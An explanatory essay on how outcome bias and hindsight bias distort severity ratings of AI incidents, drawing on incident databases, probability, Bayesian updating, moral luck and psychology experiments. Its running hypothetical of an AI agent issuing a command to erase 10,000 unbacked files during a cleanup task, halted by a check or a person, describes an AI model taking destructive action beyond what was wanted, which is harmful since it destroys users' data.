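# Outcome bias and hindsight bias in rating the severity of AI incidents

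## How AI incidents are recorded and rated for severity

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm or near harm. Examples include a driverless car hitting a pedestrian and a fraud in which criminals clone a relative's voice. Several organisations collect records of such events, mostly from news reports, and some also score their severity. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists uses for these records, from preventing repeat incidents to estimating risks for insurance policies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) made severity one of seven mandatory items in its reporting framework for AI incidents.

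A rater is the person or language model that assigns a severity score. Raters almost always work after the incident is over, so they know whether anyone got hurt and can often see how much press it drew. This knowledge can lead to two errors of judgement, outcome bias and hindsight bias.

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the same decision or conduct as better or worse because of how it turned out. A rater shows it by calling a careless software release a serious failing when it deletes a customer's records, but a minor one when the same carelessness happens to affect only an empty folder.

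Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, after learning an outcome, that it was more likely or more foreseeable than it was. For example, a rater who reads that records were lost may conclude that anyone could have predicted the loss.

"Severity" can mean realised severity, which is how bad the harm that occurred was, or potential severity, which is how bad the harm could credibly have been, judged on what was knowable before the event ended. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives an example in which the two differ. A self-driving car fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle, and drives through. In one version the car injures a pedestrian, in another the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, and in a third nobody is at the crossing. Realised severity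 is an injury in the first version and nothing in the other two, although the fault in the car is the same in all three.

Potential severity is the same in the two versions with a pedestrian. The version with an empty crossing is harder to judge because probability also matters. OECD's *Name it to tame it*, a summary of the organisation's definitions, treats potential harm as a risk, which depends on both the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences. If the crossing was in a city centre during a sunny evening rush hour, it was empty by luck. On a remote country road soon after sunrise, it was likely to be empty from the start, and a fair rater may count that because the place and the hour were knowable beforehand.

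Raters have to consider an incident's outcome when they score its realised severity. They make a mistake if they also let the outcome decide how they rate its potential severity or judge how carefully somebody acted.

### From news article to severity score

Suppose a local newspaper reports that a woman received a call in her son's cloned voice and went to her bank to wire her savings, but an employee there grew suspicious and stopped the transfer. Similar events are common in incident databases.

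*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that an incident must pass to enter a public database. Somebody must detect the harm and recognise it as an AI failure. A record must exist, and it must reach a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's scope. Sudden, dramatic events pass easily. One of the paper's examples of a highly likely entry is an American chatbot's shocking output that goes viral and draws a company statement. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country will probably never appear. Knowledge of the outcome, and press interest in it, therefore affect which incidents are recorded before anyone rates their severity.

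A reader now submits the story to the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive that held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues counted. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the archive's purpose as making similar incidents less likely to recur. Human editors process each submission under the rules in the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), revised in October 2026. The editor checks that the story describes a specific event involving harm or credible near harm. The editor also checks that the AI system mattered, by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it.

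If the event is new, the editor opens an entry and writes a title and a description. The title states the harm or failure concretely, in the past tense. The description, usually about 500 characters, covers what happened, how AI was involved, who was harmed or nearly harmed, and any important immediate response. A rater reading the entry for the bank story would probably learn in the first line or two that the money never left the account.

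The entry then grows as later articles, lawsuits, recalls and regulators' findings about the same event are added as further reports. A rater who opens the file two years later knows more about the outcome than one who opened it in the first week, and the number of reports roughly indicates how much coverage the event received. Atherton and McGregor address part of this problem by warning editors against hindsight bias, which they describe as treating a later recall, verdict or disclosure as though the risk had been obvious when the incident happened. They advise editors to keep the chronology and separate what people knew at each stage. Their list of common editorial biases does not include outcome bias.

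Editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) don't assign severity scores. Scoring happens elsewhere, most visibly in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to rate harm based on the AIID's reports. Those reports usually focus on how the incident ended. No one, from the journalist to the scorer, rates the event as it stood before the outcome was known.

### The near-harm rule

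The bank story qualifies for the AIID although nobody lost money, because the database includes near harm as well as harm. For Atherton and McGregor, near harm means that an outside factor interrupted events which an AI system had helped to set in motion and which might easily have ended in harm. That factor must be independent of the system, so a built-in safeguard that worked as designed usually does not count.

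They give four examples. A robot behaving dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power counts as near harm. A robot detecting its own abnormal movement and shutting down usually does not. A voice-cloning scam that a bank employee stops just before the victim transfers money is near harm, provided the sources document both the chain of events and the intervention. An incorrect chatbot answer that nobody relies on is usually a product error or an "issue", the database's term for a hazard or concern that has not yet led to a qualifying event.

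Atherton and McGregor tell editors that a false or offensive chatbot response is not automatically an incident. They ask editors to look also for a user who relied on the response, a disclosure of private information, psychological injury, or a credible chain of events that nearly led to harm. Publicity is not one of these criteria, but it is what brings such responses to editors' attention, so the rule matters most for the responses that get the most publicity.

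The rule is also awkward to apply to halted agent mishaps, in which an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks through tools and permissions) begins a harmful action and someone or something stops it before the harm is complete. A barrier is anything that stands between an event and harm, such as a permission check, a backup or a person watching. There is usually no incident if the agent's own permission check refuses a command to delete a database, because the safeguard worked, but there is one if an engineer from another department happens to notice the deletion and stops the agent.

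A rescue by an employee whose job is to watch the agent could count as internal or external. Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly enough to include human operators and organisational workflows. On that definition, the employee is part of the system and the rescue was internal. But the employee can equally be compared to the worker who cut the robot's power, which would make the rescue external. The four examples do not settle the matter, and two careful editors could decide it differently.

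A rule like this is necessary because otherwise every blocked command would count as an incident. But it sorts events by what stopped them, not by how bad they could have been. If a single permission check stopped an agent from erasing a hospital's records, the database will usually omit the event, yet it may include a narrowly avoided low-speed collision.

### How other schemes treat harm that did not happen

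There was no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, according to Wei and Heim, and the definitions in use differ most on events that ended well.

In CSET's framework, a "harm event" is an occasion when harm definitely occurred, and a "harm issue" is one when it did not but reasonably could have. A near miss is a harm issue in which only randomness, luck or an atypical intervention prevented the harm. The three versions of the red-light story therefore receive different codes: harm event, near miss, and harm issue with no imminent danger.

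When Hoffmann and Frase adapted the framework to the AIID, they kept these distinctions only for tangible harm, which means injury, financial loss and physical damage. They did not separate actual from possible harm when it was intangible, such as hateful content or discrimination. They explain that the line was too unclear and that news reports often lacked the necessary detail. An offensive chatbot output therefore gets no code to show whether it hurt anyone.

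Reports can contain too little detail to show even whether an event caused harm or nearly did. Of 100 incidents annotated under CSET's first taxonomy and displayed in the AI Incident Database, annotators found harm in 41 and a near miss in 15, and marked the remaining 44 as unclear or unknown. Hoffmann and Frase left severity for a future version of their framework. CSET stopped annotating in June 2024, after nearly 300 incidents.

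The OECD defines an AI incident differently, as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), the OECD paper behind these definitions, classes near misses as hazards. The bank story is therefore an incident in the AIID but a hazard under the OECD definitions, a difference that matters when comparing counts from the two sources.

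The OECD's definitions also distinguish levels of severity. A serious incident involves death, serious harm to health or comparable damage, and a disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. A serious hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to either. This last category is valuable because it lets raters call an event "serious" for its potential harm, even if it injured nobody.

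The OECD's monitor depends heavily on how the press reports an event. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models classify each event, and then each news article about it, as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. If the articles' labels differ, the event gets the most common one. Another model writes the severity entry from the top three articles, ranked by the standing of their outlets. The monitor gathers coverage for up to four days after an event, when attention peaks.

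The MIT tracker has the most detailed severity scale of the four. Ten of its 13 categories derive from CSET's taxonomy:

- physical harm, damage to infrastructure, damage to property, financial loss and environmental damage;
- toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, violations of human or civil rights, harm to democratic norms and infringement of privacy.

The other three categories are psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Each category has five levels, from Negligible (1) to Catastrophic (5). The levels are relative within a category. Mylius, who built the original tool, does not claim in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) that a given level of privacy infringement is as severe as the same level of physical harm.

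On this scale, Negligible includes incidents with no reported harm of the type being rated, so the tracker measures realised severity. The bank story should score Negligible for financial loss, whether the woman was about to send fifty dollars or everything she owned. It can score higher for another type of harm only if the reports mention that harm, such as her distress. The MIT AI Risk Initiative offers a preset search for malicious-actor incidents with severe or catastrophic harm (level 4 and above), which would not return the bank story.

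| Scheme | Harm occurred | Harm nearly occurred | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Incident | Incident, if an external factor prevented the harm | No score |
| CSET | Harm event | Near miss, a kind of harm issue (tangible harm only) | Left for a future version |
| OECD | Incident, serious incident or disaster | Hazard or serious hazard | Graded definitions; the monitor adds a severity entry |
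| MIT tracker | Level depends on the harm reported | Negligible where no harm is reported | Five levels in each of 13 categories |

### Measuring agreement between raters

One rater's judgement may be idiosyncratic, so projects often have two people rate the same event. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* describe this practice at CSET, where two annotators independently classified every incident before peer review. Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which independent raters give the same code, beyond what chance would produce. The usual measures are Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha.

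Take two raters who each sort 100 incidents into "serious" and "not serious". They both say "serious" for 10 incidents and "not serious" for 75. In 10 cases only the first rater says "serious", and in 5 cases only the second does. They agree on 85 of 100, which sounds good. But most incidents in this pile look minor to both raters, so they would often agree even if they assigned their labels at random. The first rater uses "serious" 20% of the time and the second 15%. Chance alone would make them agree on "serious" in 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of cases and on "not serious" in 0.80 × 0.85 = 68%, or 71% in total. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the raters actually fill:

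κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Alpha is calculated from disagreement. The raters disagree on 15% of the incidents. Two ratings drawn at random from all 200, of which 35 are "serious", would differ about 29% of the time. Alpha is 1 − 0.15/0.29, again about 0.48. The two measures give nearly the same result in a case this simple. Alpha becomes more useful when there are more than two raters or some ratings are missing. It can also give larger disagreements more weight, so that on a five-level severity scale a 1 against a 5 counts more than a 4 against a 5.

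Neither number measures whether the raters are right. Two people who know that the bank stopped the transfer may agree on "negligible" even when the question was how bad the event could have been. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that its language model matches human experts about as well as they match one another, but if the experts based their ratings on the outcome, the model may have done so too.

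## When knowing the outcome is evidence and when it is bias

Calling a rating biased requires some idea of what an unbiased rating would have been. For potential severity, probability theory supplies one. An event in progress can end in several ways, and its potential severity is the sum, over all those possible endings, of the probability of each ending times the harm it would do:

potential severity = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

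Each p is the probability of an ending, judged on what was knowable before the event ended, and each h is the harm in that ending. The formula quantifies the OECD's view of potential harm as a risk. The European Union's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk in the same way.

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to clear out old storage, and the agent issues a command that would erase a folder of 10,000 files with no backup. Someone stops the command before it erases any files. For simplicity, assume that either all the files would be lost or none would. If the chance of loss was 40% when the agent issued the command, potential severity was 0.4 × 10,000 + 0.6 × 0 = 4,000 files, while realised severity was zero.

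The figure of 4,000 files is an average over many such events, none of which could destroy exactly that number. It doesn't show how bad the worst case is, since a guaranteed loss of 4,000 files would get the same score. A rater who cares most about disasters should also record the worst credible outcome.

The calculation also depends on which moment the rater chooses. The chance of loss may have been 1% when the company switched the agent on and 40% once the agent had issued the command. Either moment is defensible, but a rater who uses the first for one incident and the second for another cannot compare the two incidents.

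### Why severity levels do not multiply

Strictly speaking, severity levels cannot be averaged the way file counts can, because they are ordinal. Level 4 is worse than level 3, but nobody has established by how much.

When severity scores are averaged by probability, the ranking of two events can depend on how the severity levels are numbered. On a scale from 1 to 5, event A, with an even chance of ending at level 1 or level 5, scores 3. Event B, which is certain to end at level 4, scores 4, so B looks worse. If the same five levels are numbered 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, their order is unchanged, but A scores about 5,000 and B scores 1,000, so A looks worse.

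A risk matrix, which is a grid of likelihood levels against severity levels, has a related weakness. Cox, quoted in *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), found that typical matrices can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and can give identical ratings to very different risks. The sum is therefore safest in natural units such as files, money or injuries. If a scheme has only levels, a rater can still state the probability alongside the severity level without multiplying them.

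### Where each bias enters

Hindsight bias changes a rater's probability estimates. A rater who knows that the files survived may put the chance of loss at 10%, which lowers potential severity from 4,000 files to 1,000. Had the files been lost, the same rater might have said 90%, which gives 9,000 files. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) distinguishes three components: distorted memory, beliefs about how likely an event objectively was, and beliefs about one's own ability to predict it. A rater who first learns of an incident after it is over has no earlier forecast to misremember, so beliefs about the event's likelihood matter most here.

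Outcome bias changes how a rater judges conduct. A rater can keep the estimated chance of loss at 40% and still excuse the missing backup because nothing was lost. In principle, this does not affect potential severity, because the calculation does not include a judgment of conduct. But a rater who uses a single label such as "serious" can easily mix the two.

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) includes a diagram of two ways that knowing an outcome can affect how people evaluate a decision. It can change how probable they judge the outcome to have been, which then changes their evaluation, or it can change the evaluation directly. Baron and Hershey expected the two effects to work together in real life and distort judgement more than either would alone.

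Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, tried to separate the direct effect of an outcome on how people judge a decision from its effect through how foreseeable the outcome seems. Shortly after the 2012 Games, they asked British and German volunteers how well the Games had gone, how foreseeable that had been, and how good the decision to choose London was. Across 282 usable responses, people who thought better of the Games also thought better of the decision (correlations of 0.46 in the British sample and 0.36 in the German). Perceived foreseeability had a separate, weaker effect on ratings of the decision. The researchers found no significant sign that opinions of the Games affected those ratings through foreseeability.

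That was a correlational survey about a sporting event, and people who already liked the choice of London may simply have enjoyed the Games more. But if incident raters behave the same way, giving them the correct probability would address hindsight bias but not outcome bias.

### How far one harmless ending should move a rater

A rater is justified in revising the 40% in the example somewhat after a harmless outcome, because it was an estimate and the outcome is slight evidence about whether it was right. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the rater already knew.

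The beta distribution is a standard way to represent this kind of uncertainty about an unknown probability. Suppose the rater's starting belief is Beta(4,6). Its mean is 4/(4 + 6) = 40%, and it carries about as much weight as ten earlier events of the same kind, four of which ended in loss. One more harmless outcome adds one to the second number, giving Beta(4,7). The mean falls to 4/11, or about 36%, and the expected loss falls from 4,000 files to about 3,640.

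A rater who drops to 10% after one harmless ending has lowered the estimate far more than that ending justifies. Starting from Beta(4,6), it would take 30 harmless endings in a row to bring the estimate down to 4/40, or 10%.

Strictly, the 36% fits the next event of this kind better than this one. Nobody could have known the outcome beforehand, so by the definition above, the potential severity of this event stays at 4,000 files. Someone who treats the outcome as evidence of what the chance was all along can argue for 3,640. The two figures are close to each other and far above 1,000.

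The answer depends on how strongly the rater holds the starting belief. In each row below, the rater starts at 40% and then sees one harmless outcome.

| Weight of the starting belief, in earlier events | Chance of loss afterwards | Expected loss, in files |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39.6% | 3,960 |
| 10 | 36.4% | 3,640 |
| 2 | 26.7% | 2,670 |
| 1 | 20% | 2,000 |
| One third | 10% | 1,000 |

So a drop to 10% can be justified, but only for someone whose 40% estimate carried as much weight as a third of one observation. Such a person thinks events of this kind probably end in loss either nearly always or nearly never, but has little idea which. That may be an honest position on a new type of agent with no track record, so large drops are easier to defend for AI incidents than for, say, a well-documented aircraft fault. But with the same starting belief, a single loss would have to raise the estimate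 to 85%. A rater who would drop to 10% after an escape but not rise to 85% after a loss is treating the two outcomes inconsistently.

A long run of harmless outcomes is much stronger evidence of low risk than a single harmless outcome. *Catastrophes in high risk years become less likely* (Grilo, 2024) compares the hypothesis that a high-risk year has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe with the hypothesis that the chance is 5%. Twenty such years without a catastrophe are about 375,000 times as likely under the 5% hypothesis, while one such year is only 1.9 times as likely. Applying this reasoning to AI incidents requires a fair count of harmless outcomes, and public databases miss many of them.

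### When an outcome is legitimate evidence

Baron and Hershey, often cited for showing that people misuse outcomes, begin their paper by explaining when it is right to use them. They sort information by who has it. Actor information, such as an engineer's private doubts about an agent, is known only to the decision maker. Judge information is known only to the person who evaluates the decision later, and in the cases Baron and Hershey consider, it is the outcome. Joint information is known to both people.

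Baron and Hershey argue that an outcome has no direct bearing on the quality of a decision, because nobody can know it while deciding. It can still matter indirectly, as a possible clue to actor information. For example, if a company's agent destroys a customer's data, the company may have seen warning signs that it never published. An outcome may also help people estimate probabilities in later, similar cases. In Baron and Hershey's example, a person who knows nothing about the share of red cards in a deck learns something from each draw, but would learn nothing if they knew that the deck was ordinary and put each card back.

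Outside those uses, relying on the outcome is bias. If the judge already knows everything the decision maker knew, the outcome should not affect the evaluation, and Baron and Hershey designed their experiments around that condition. They suggest several reasons why it affects people's judgments anyway. Judging by results is a good rule of thumb, so people extend it to cases where it doesn't apply. An outcome also draws attention to the arguments that fit it. When a patient dies in surgery, the risk of death becomes more prominent among the reasons for and against operating, even when people try to ignore the death. Conversely, when an agent is halted and no harm results, the outcome could make the safeguards more prominent than the gap the agent got through.

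Raters of AI incidents seldom have full information. Most work from news reports, while the developer holds the logs and test results and may prefer not to share them. Baron and Hershey say that outcomes are most useful in this situation, when the decision maker knows much more than the judge and has a motive to deceive. Courts face a similar problem, and Wittlin argues in *Hindsight Evidence* that bad outcomes can be evidence of bad decisions. So a rater who thinks somewhat worse of a company after a loss has not necessarily made an error. To show bias, a critic has to show that the rater's opinion changed more than the missing information could justify.

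Researchers have disagreed over how strictly to apply that standard. In 1992, Hershey and Baron criticised studies of judgement by outcomes for failing to establish a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replies that psychologists can study the habit without first settling whether it is an error. That is reasonable for psychology, but it does not help a database editor decide whether to correct the ratings.

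*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) is a study of how to measure the quality of decisions by people and language models. Helzner points out that outcomes usually depend on how an uncertainty resolves, which the decision maker does not control. Scoring decisions by their outcomes is defensible only under strong assumptions, such as that the decision maker has the right incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities.

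### The case that hindsight bias is rational

The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further than Baron and Hershey. In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, he argues that when people learn that something happened, they should often become more confident that the earlier evidence pointed towards it.

The first of his two reasons is that outsiders rarely have all the evidence that people had at the time. For example, a long-serving railway employee has seen things that aren't in any briefing document. Since evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, a derailment is some reason to think that the employee's full evidence pointed towards a derailment. This is similar to Baron and Hershey's point about actor information.

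The second reason applies even to a judge who has all the evidence, because a person can be unsure what a body of evidence supports. Hedden imagines somebody who analyses data on a chemical and a rare cancer but has forgotten part of a formula. One version of the formula gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of cancer, and the other gives 0.1%. The analyst doesn't know which version is right, so they estimate the chance at 50%. If the person then develops cancer, the analyst should be almost sure that the first version was correct.

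This is the extreme case of the table's bottom row. The analyst had almost no evidence for the 50% estimate, so a single outcome overturned it. A rater who cannot interpret an agent's technical logs may be in much the same position, but one who knows that four of ten comparable events ended in loss has enough evidence that a single outcome should not overturn their estimate.

Hedden grants that people can shift their judgments too far after learning an outcome, or shift them for bad reasons such as a wish for closure or self-esteem. His argument therefore establishes the direction of a reasonable shift but not its size. *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* (2024), a reply to Hedden, argues that psychologists often already recognised his principles and designed their studies around them, and that ample evidence of both biases remains. The two positions are compatible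 for a severity rater, because some shift is rational and people may still shift too far. Hedden's argument also implies that hiding outcomes from raters can deprive them of useful evidence.

### Luck and barriers

The most serious objection to ignoring a harmless outcome is that it may be evidence that a safeguard works. If a well-designed permission check blocked the agent's command to erase the files, then the files were never in much danger, and a rater who still puts the risk of losing them at 40% is ignoring that evidence.

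The objection is correct but incomplete, and a small calculation shows how much it can matter. Suppose the rater does not know whether the company's permission check works. If it works, the chance of loss is 2%. If it doesn't, the files survive only when somebody happens to notice in time, and the chance of loss is 78%. With even odds, the overall chance is 40%, as before. A harmless ending has a probability of 98% if the check works and 22% if it doesn't, so Bayes' rule raises the probability that it works from 50% to about 82%. After one harmless ending, the rater can therefore lower the estimated chance of loss in the next such event from 40% to 16% without any bias.

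But a rater often knows more than that nothing was lost. The report may also describe what stopped the agent, and that detail changes the answer. If the check refused the command, then the check was working, and the company could have learned this before the event ended by testing it. The chance of loss was about 2% and the potential severity about 200 files. If instead an engineer from another department happened to open the folder and saw files about to disappear, the command had already got past the check, so the check did not work. In that case, the chance of loss was 78% and the potential severity 7,800 files.

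Both stories end the same way, but an unbiased rater should lower the estimate after one and raise it after the other. Raters therefore need to assess luck and barriers separately. A barrier deserves credit to the extent that it would probably work again, but a lucky escape deserves none because it leaves the danger unchanged. Many real cases fall in between, such as when a bank employee with some training in spotting fraud catches perhaps half the attempts. In these cases, the rater needs to estimate how often the intervention would succeed.

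American aviation authorities have long made a similar distinction. In the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard* (2012), an event is "critical" if chance, rather than a pilot's action, prevented a collision. It is "potential" if the aircraft would probably have collided had neither pilot acted, and "no hazard" if their direction and altitude made a collision improbable even without evasive action. None of these events ended in a collision, but the classification treats escapes by luck as the most dangerous. This method needs good information, which even aviation does not always have. Of 138 reports in 2005, 29 had no classification, for reasons that included insufficient evidence and unfinished investigations. News reports about AI agents will often be less detailed than pilots' reports.

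Lowering an incident's severity score because a barrier prevented harm can be risky. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, notes that redundant layers of protection can obscure signs of danger. If a permission check blocks an agent's destructive commands every week, each event deserves a low score, but the attempts are still worth recording because the company may later remove the check or give the agent a task that the check does not cover.

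### Moral luck

A philosophical debate about luck and blame might seem to threaten the distinction between an event and its outcome. Suppose two drivers neglect to have their brakes checked, and the brakes of both cars fail, but only one driver finds a child in the road. Most people blame that driver more, although the only difference between the two is luck.

Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this problem famous in the 1970s under the name "moral luck". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) explains that everyday judgements conflict with the Control Principle, which holds that people can be morally assessed only for what depends on factors under their control. Some philosophers accept that results rightly affect blame. Others reject this and explain why results still influence our judgements. One explanation is that judges rarely know a person's exact intentions,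 so they use success or failure as a fallible clue, much as Baron and Hershey's judges use outcomes to guess at actor information. Michael Zimmerman distinguishes how much a person is responsible for from how responsible the person is. On his view, the first driver is responsible for more things, including an injury, but both drivers are equally to blame.

Raters can assess severity without deciding whether moral luck exists, because severity is not blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes judgements of responsibility from judgements that a state of affairs is good or bad. Realised severity is a judgement of the second kind, so it includes the child's injury whoever is at fault. Potential severity is the sum of possible harms weighted by their probabilities, so it is the same for both drivers if a child was equally likely to be on either road. Somebody who believes in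 moral luck can blame the driver who injured the child more than the other driver and still give the two brake failures the same potential severity.

The debate over moral luck matters if a regulator uses severity scores to set penalties, because someone who believes in moral luck has a reason to want penalties to reflect results. Realised severity already records those results, so adjusting potential severity as well is unnecessary and would count the same luck twice.

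## Experiments that change only the ending of a case

A real incident has only one ending, so nobody can check how its rater would have scored it after a different one. Psychologists avoid this problem by writing a short case with two or more endings, keeping the rest of the text identical, and randomly assigning each reader one ending. If the groups are large enough and their ratings differ, the ending is almost certainly the cause.

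### Estimating probabilities after the event

The best-known early experiments of this kind date from 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes three of them.

In the first experiment, students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. That passage mentions that the Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men but knew the mountains, and that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". One group then estimated the probability of each of four results: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Four other groups read the same passage plus a sentence saying which result had happened. Each group was given a different result, so the sentence was false for three of them.

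Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory was 21% among students who read no ending and 38% among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff ran six such tests, each with 80 to 100 students, on four events. Students rated all 24 endings as more probable when they had read that those endings happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Reading an ending about doubled its estimated odds, with the largest increases for the endings that had seemed least likely.

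Only about 2% of the students who read an ending gave it a probability of 100%. A rater can therefore show hindsight bias while still believing that the event could have ended differently.

Fischhoff concedes that this first result might not be an error. Nobody knows the true probability of a British victory in 1814, and a reader may properly learn something about it from how the war ended. His other two experiments avoid most of this difficulty because they ask a question with a right answer. Eighty students read an ending and were told to answer as if they had not. They still rated that ending 9.2 points more likely than students who had not read one, which was not significantly less than the difference in the first experiment. Another 94 students read an ending and guessed the answers of people who had not, and their guesses for that ending were 8.7 points higher than those people's answers.

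A rater who estimates potential severity has to set aside a known ending, as those 174 students had to. The students mostly failed, even though they had no stake in the result.

### Judging the decision itself

Baron and Hershey tested whether an ending affects how people judge a decision even when the probabilities are known, so they stated the probabilities in each case. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, they rated decisions an average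 of 0.70 points higher when the ending was good.

Each student rated both versions of a case, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it. The two ratings were equal in 46% of pairs, so the design probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

Readers of a medical case may suspect that the doctor knew more than they are told. The third experiment avoided this problem by using gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where the person choosing could have no extra information. When a man chose an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200, students rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, on a scale from −30 to 30. Students also rated the choice of the certain $200 higher if the gamble he had turned down would have lost.

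The fifth experiment addresses the objection that the students had little except the outcome to judge by. The 111 participants read about a fellow student who twice chose a deck of cards on behalf of them both. Each time, a red card would win them $20 each. In one version, the student began with a deck of unknown composition and then switched to an ordinary one. Switching makes more sense after a loss than after a win, since a black card suggests that the unknown deck has few red cards. The student who lost was therefore the better decision maker. Yet after two wins, 13 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them again and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 less.

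These samples were small. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient made the decision, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings, was 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large.

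Two features of the design may have enlarged the effect. Aiyer and colleagues used only one of the original 15 cases, and participants had to correctly answer whether the operation succeeded before they could begin rating, which may have made the ending harder to ignore. No group read the case without an ending, so the experiment cannot show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

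### Do people think outcomes should count?

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight participants in their first experiment whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no, yet those seven had shown the bias. Aiyer and colleagues found the same bias among participants who said that outcomes definitely or probably should not count. This group rated the decision 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure (d = 0.64, 95% CI 0.21 to 1.08). The estimate is rough because the group had only 44 people.

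Those 44 were about 6% of everyone who completed the survey. The average answer to the question was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant that outcomes should definitely count, so most participants were doing what they thought was right. They were still wrong by Baron and Hershey's standard, because the text told them everything that the decision maker knew. In an incident database, some raters will let the outcome affect their ratings despite believing that it shouldn't, but many others may never have accepted that it shouldn't.

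Outcomes affect some kinds of evaluation less reliably. In *Nameless+harmless=blameless* (2010), Gino, Shu and Bazerman reported that endings decided by chance changed people's ratings of how ethical a decision was, especially when the text identified the victim. In *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*, Li, Moore and colleagues (2025), including Bazerman, tried to repeat one of those studies, but their preregistered main analysis did not reproduce the result. Because the replication tested ratings of ethics, it does not undermine the findings on decision quality. It is, however, a reason for caution in extending those findings to severity, which is a different judgement from either.

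### How large is hindsight bias?

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, report the size of hindsight bias on different scales, so their figures can't be compared directly. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found r = 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found d = 0.39.

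Most of the difference is in the units. The first figure is a correlation between knowing the outcome and the estimate a person gives, and the second is a standardised gap between averages. For two groups of equal size, one converts to the other:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.34 / √(1 − 0.029) ≈ 0.35

The remaining gap, between 0.35 and 0.39, is small, and different selections of studies could easily account for it.

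If estimates follow a bell curve, a d of 0.39 means that a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will give it a higher probability than a randomly chosen person who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham call the effect small and calculate that it would change nobody's decision in some conditions, and the decisions of at most 7% to 27% of people in others. An effect of this size may be tolerable in a single case, but it is more of a problem in a database of a thousand incidents, because random errors in the scores tend to cancel out while a bias in one direction does not.

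The averages also combine very different tasks. Both teams found that "almanac" questions, which ask for facts such as the distance between two cities, produce unusually large effects. Guilbault and colleagues report smaller effects for real events and case histories, and smaller effects for good or bad outcomes than for neutral ones. AI incident records are case histories, and their outcomes are rarely neutral, so the average of 0.39 may be too high for them.

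Aiyer and colleagues compared a good ending with a bad one, whereas hindsight studies typically compare a known ending with none. These figures therefore don't show that outcome bias, at 0.77 to 1.10, is two or three times as strong as hindsight bias.

FORRT's public list of replication studies records one success and two failures for Fischhoff's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. In the successful one, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen and colleagues repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found an average d of 0.60. They also repeated a 1977 study, *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, with 608 people and found that knowing a result affects forecasts too (d = 0.40).

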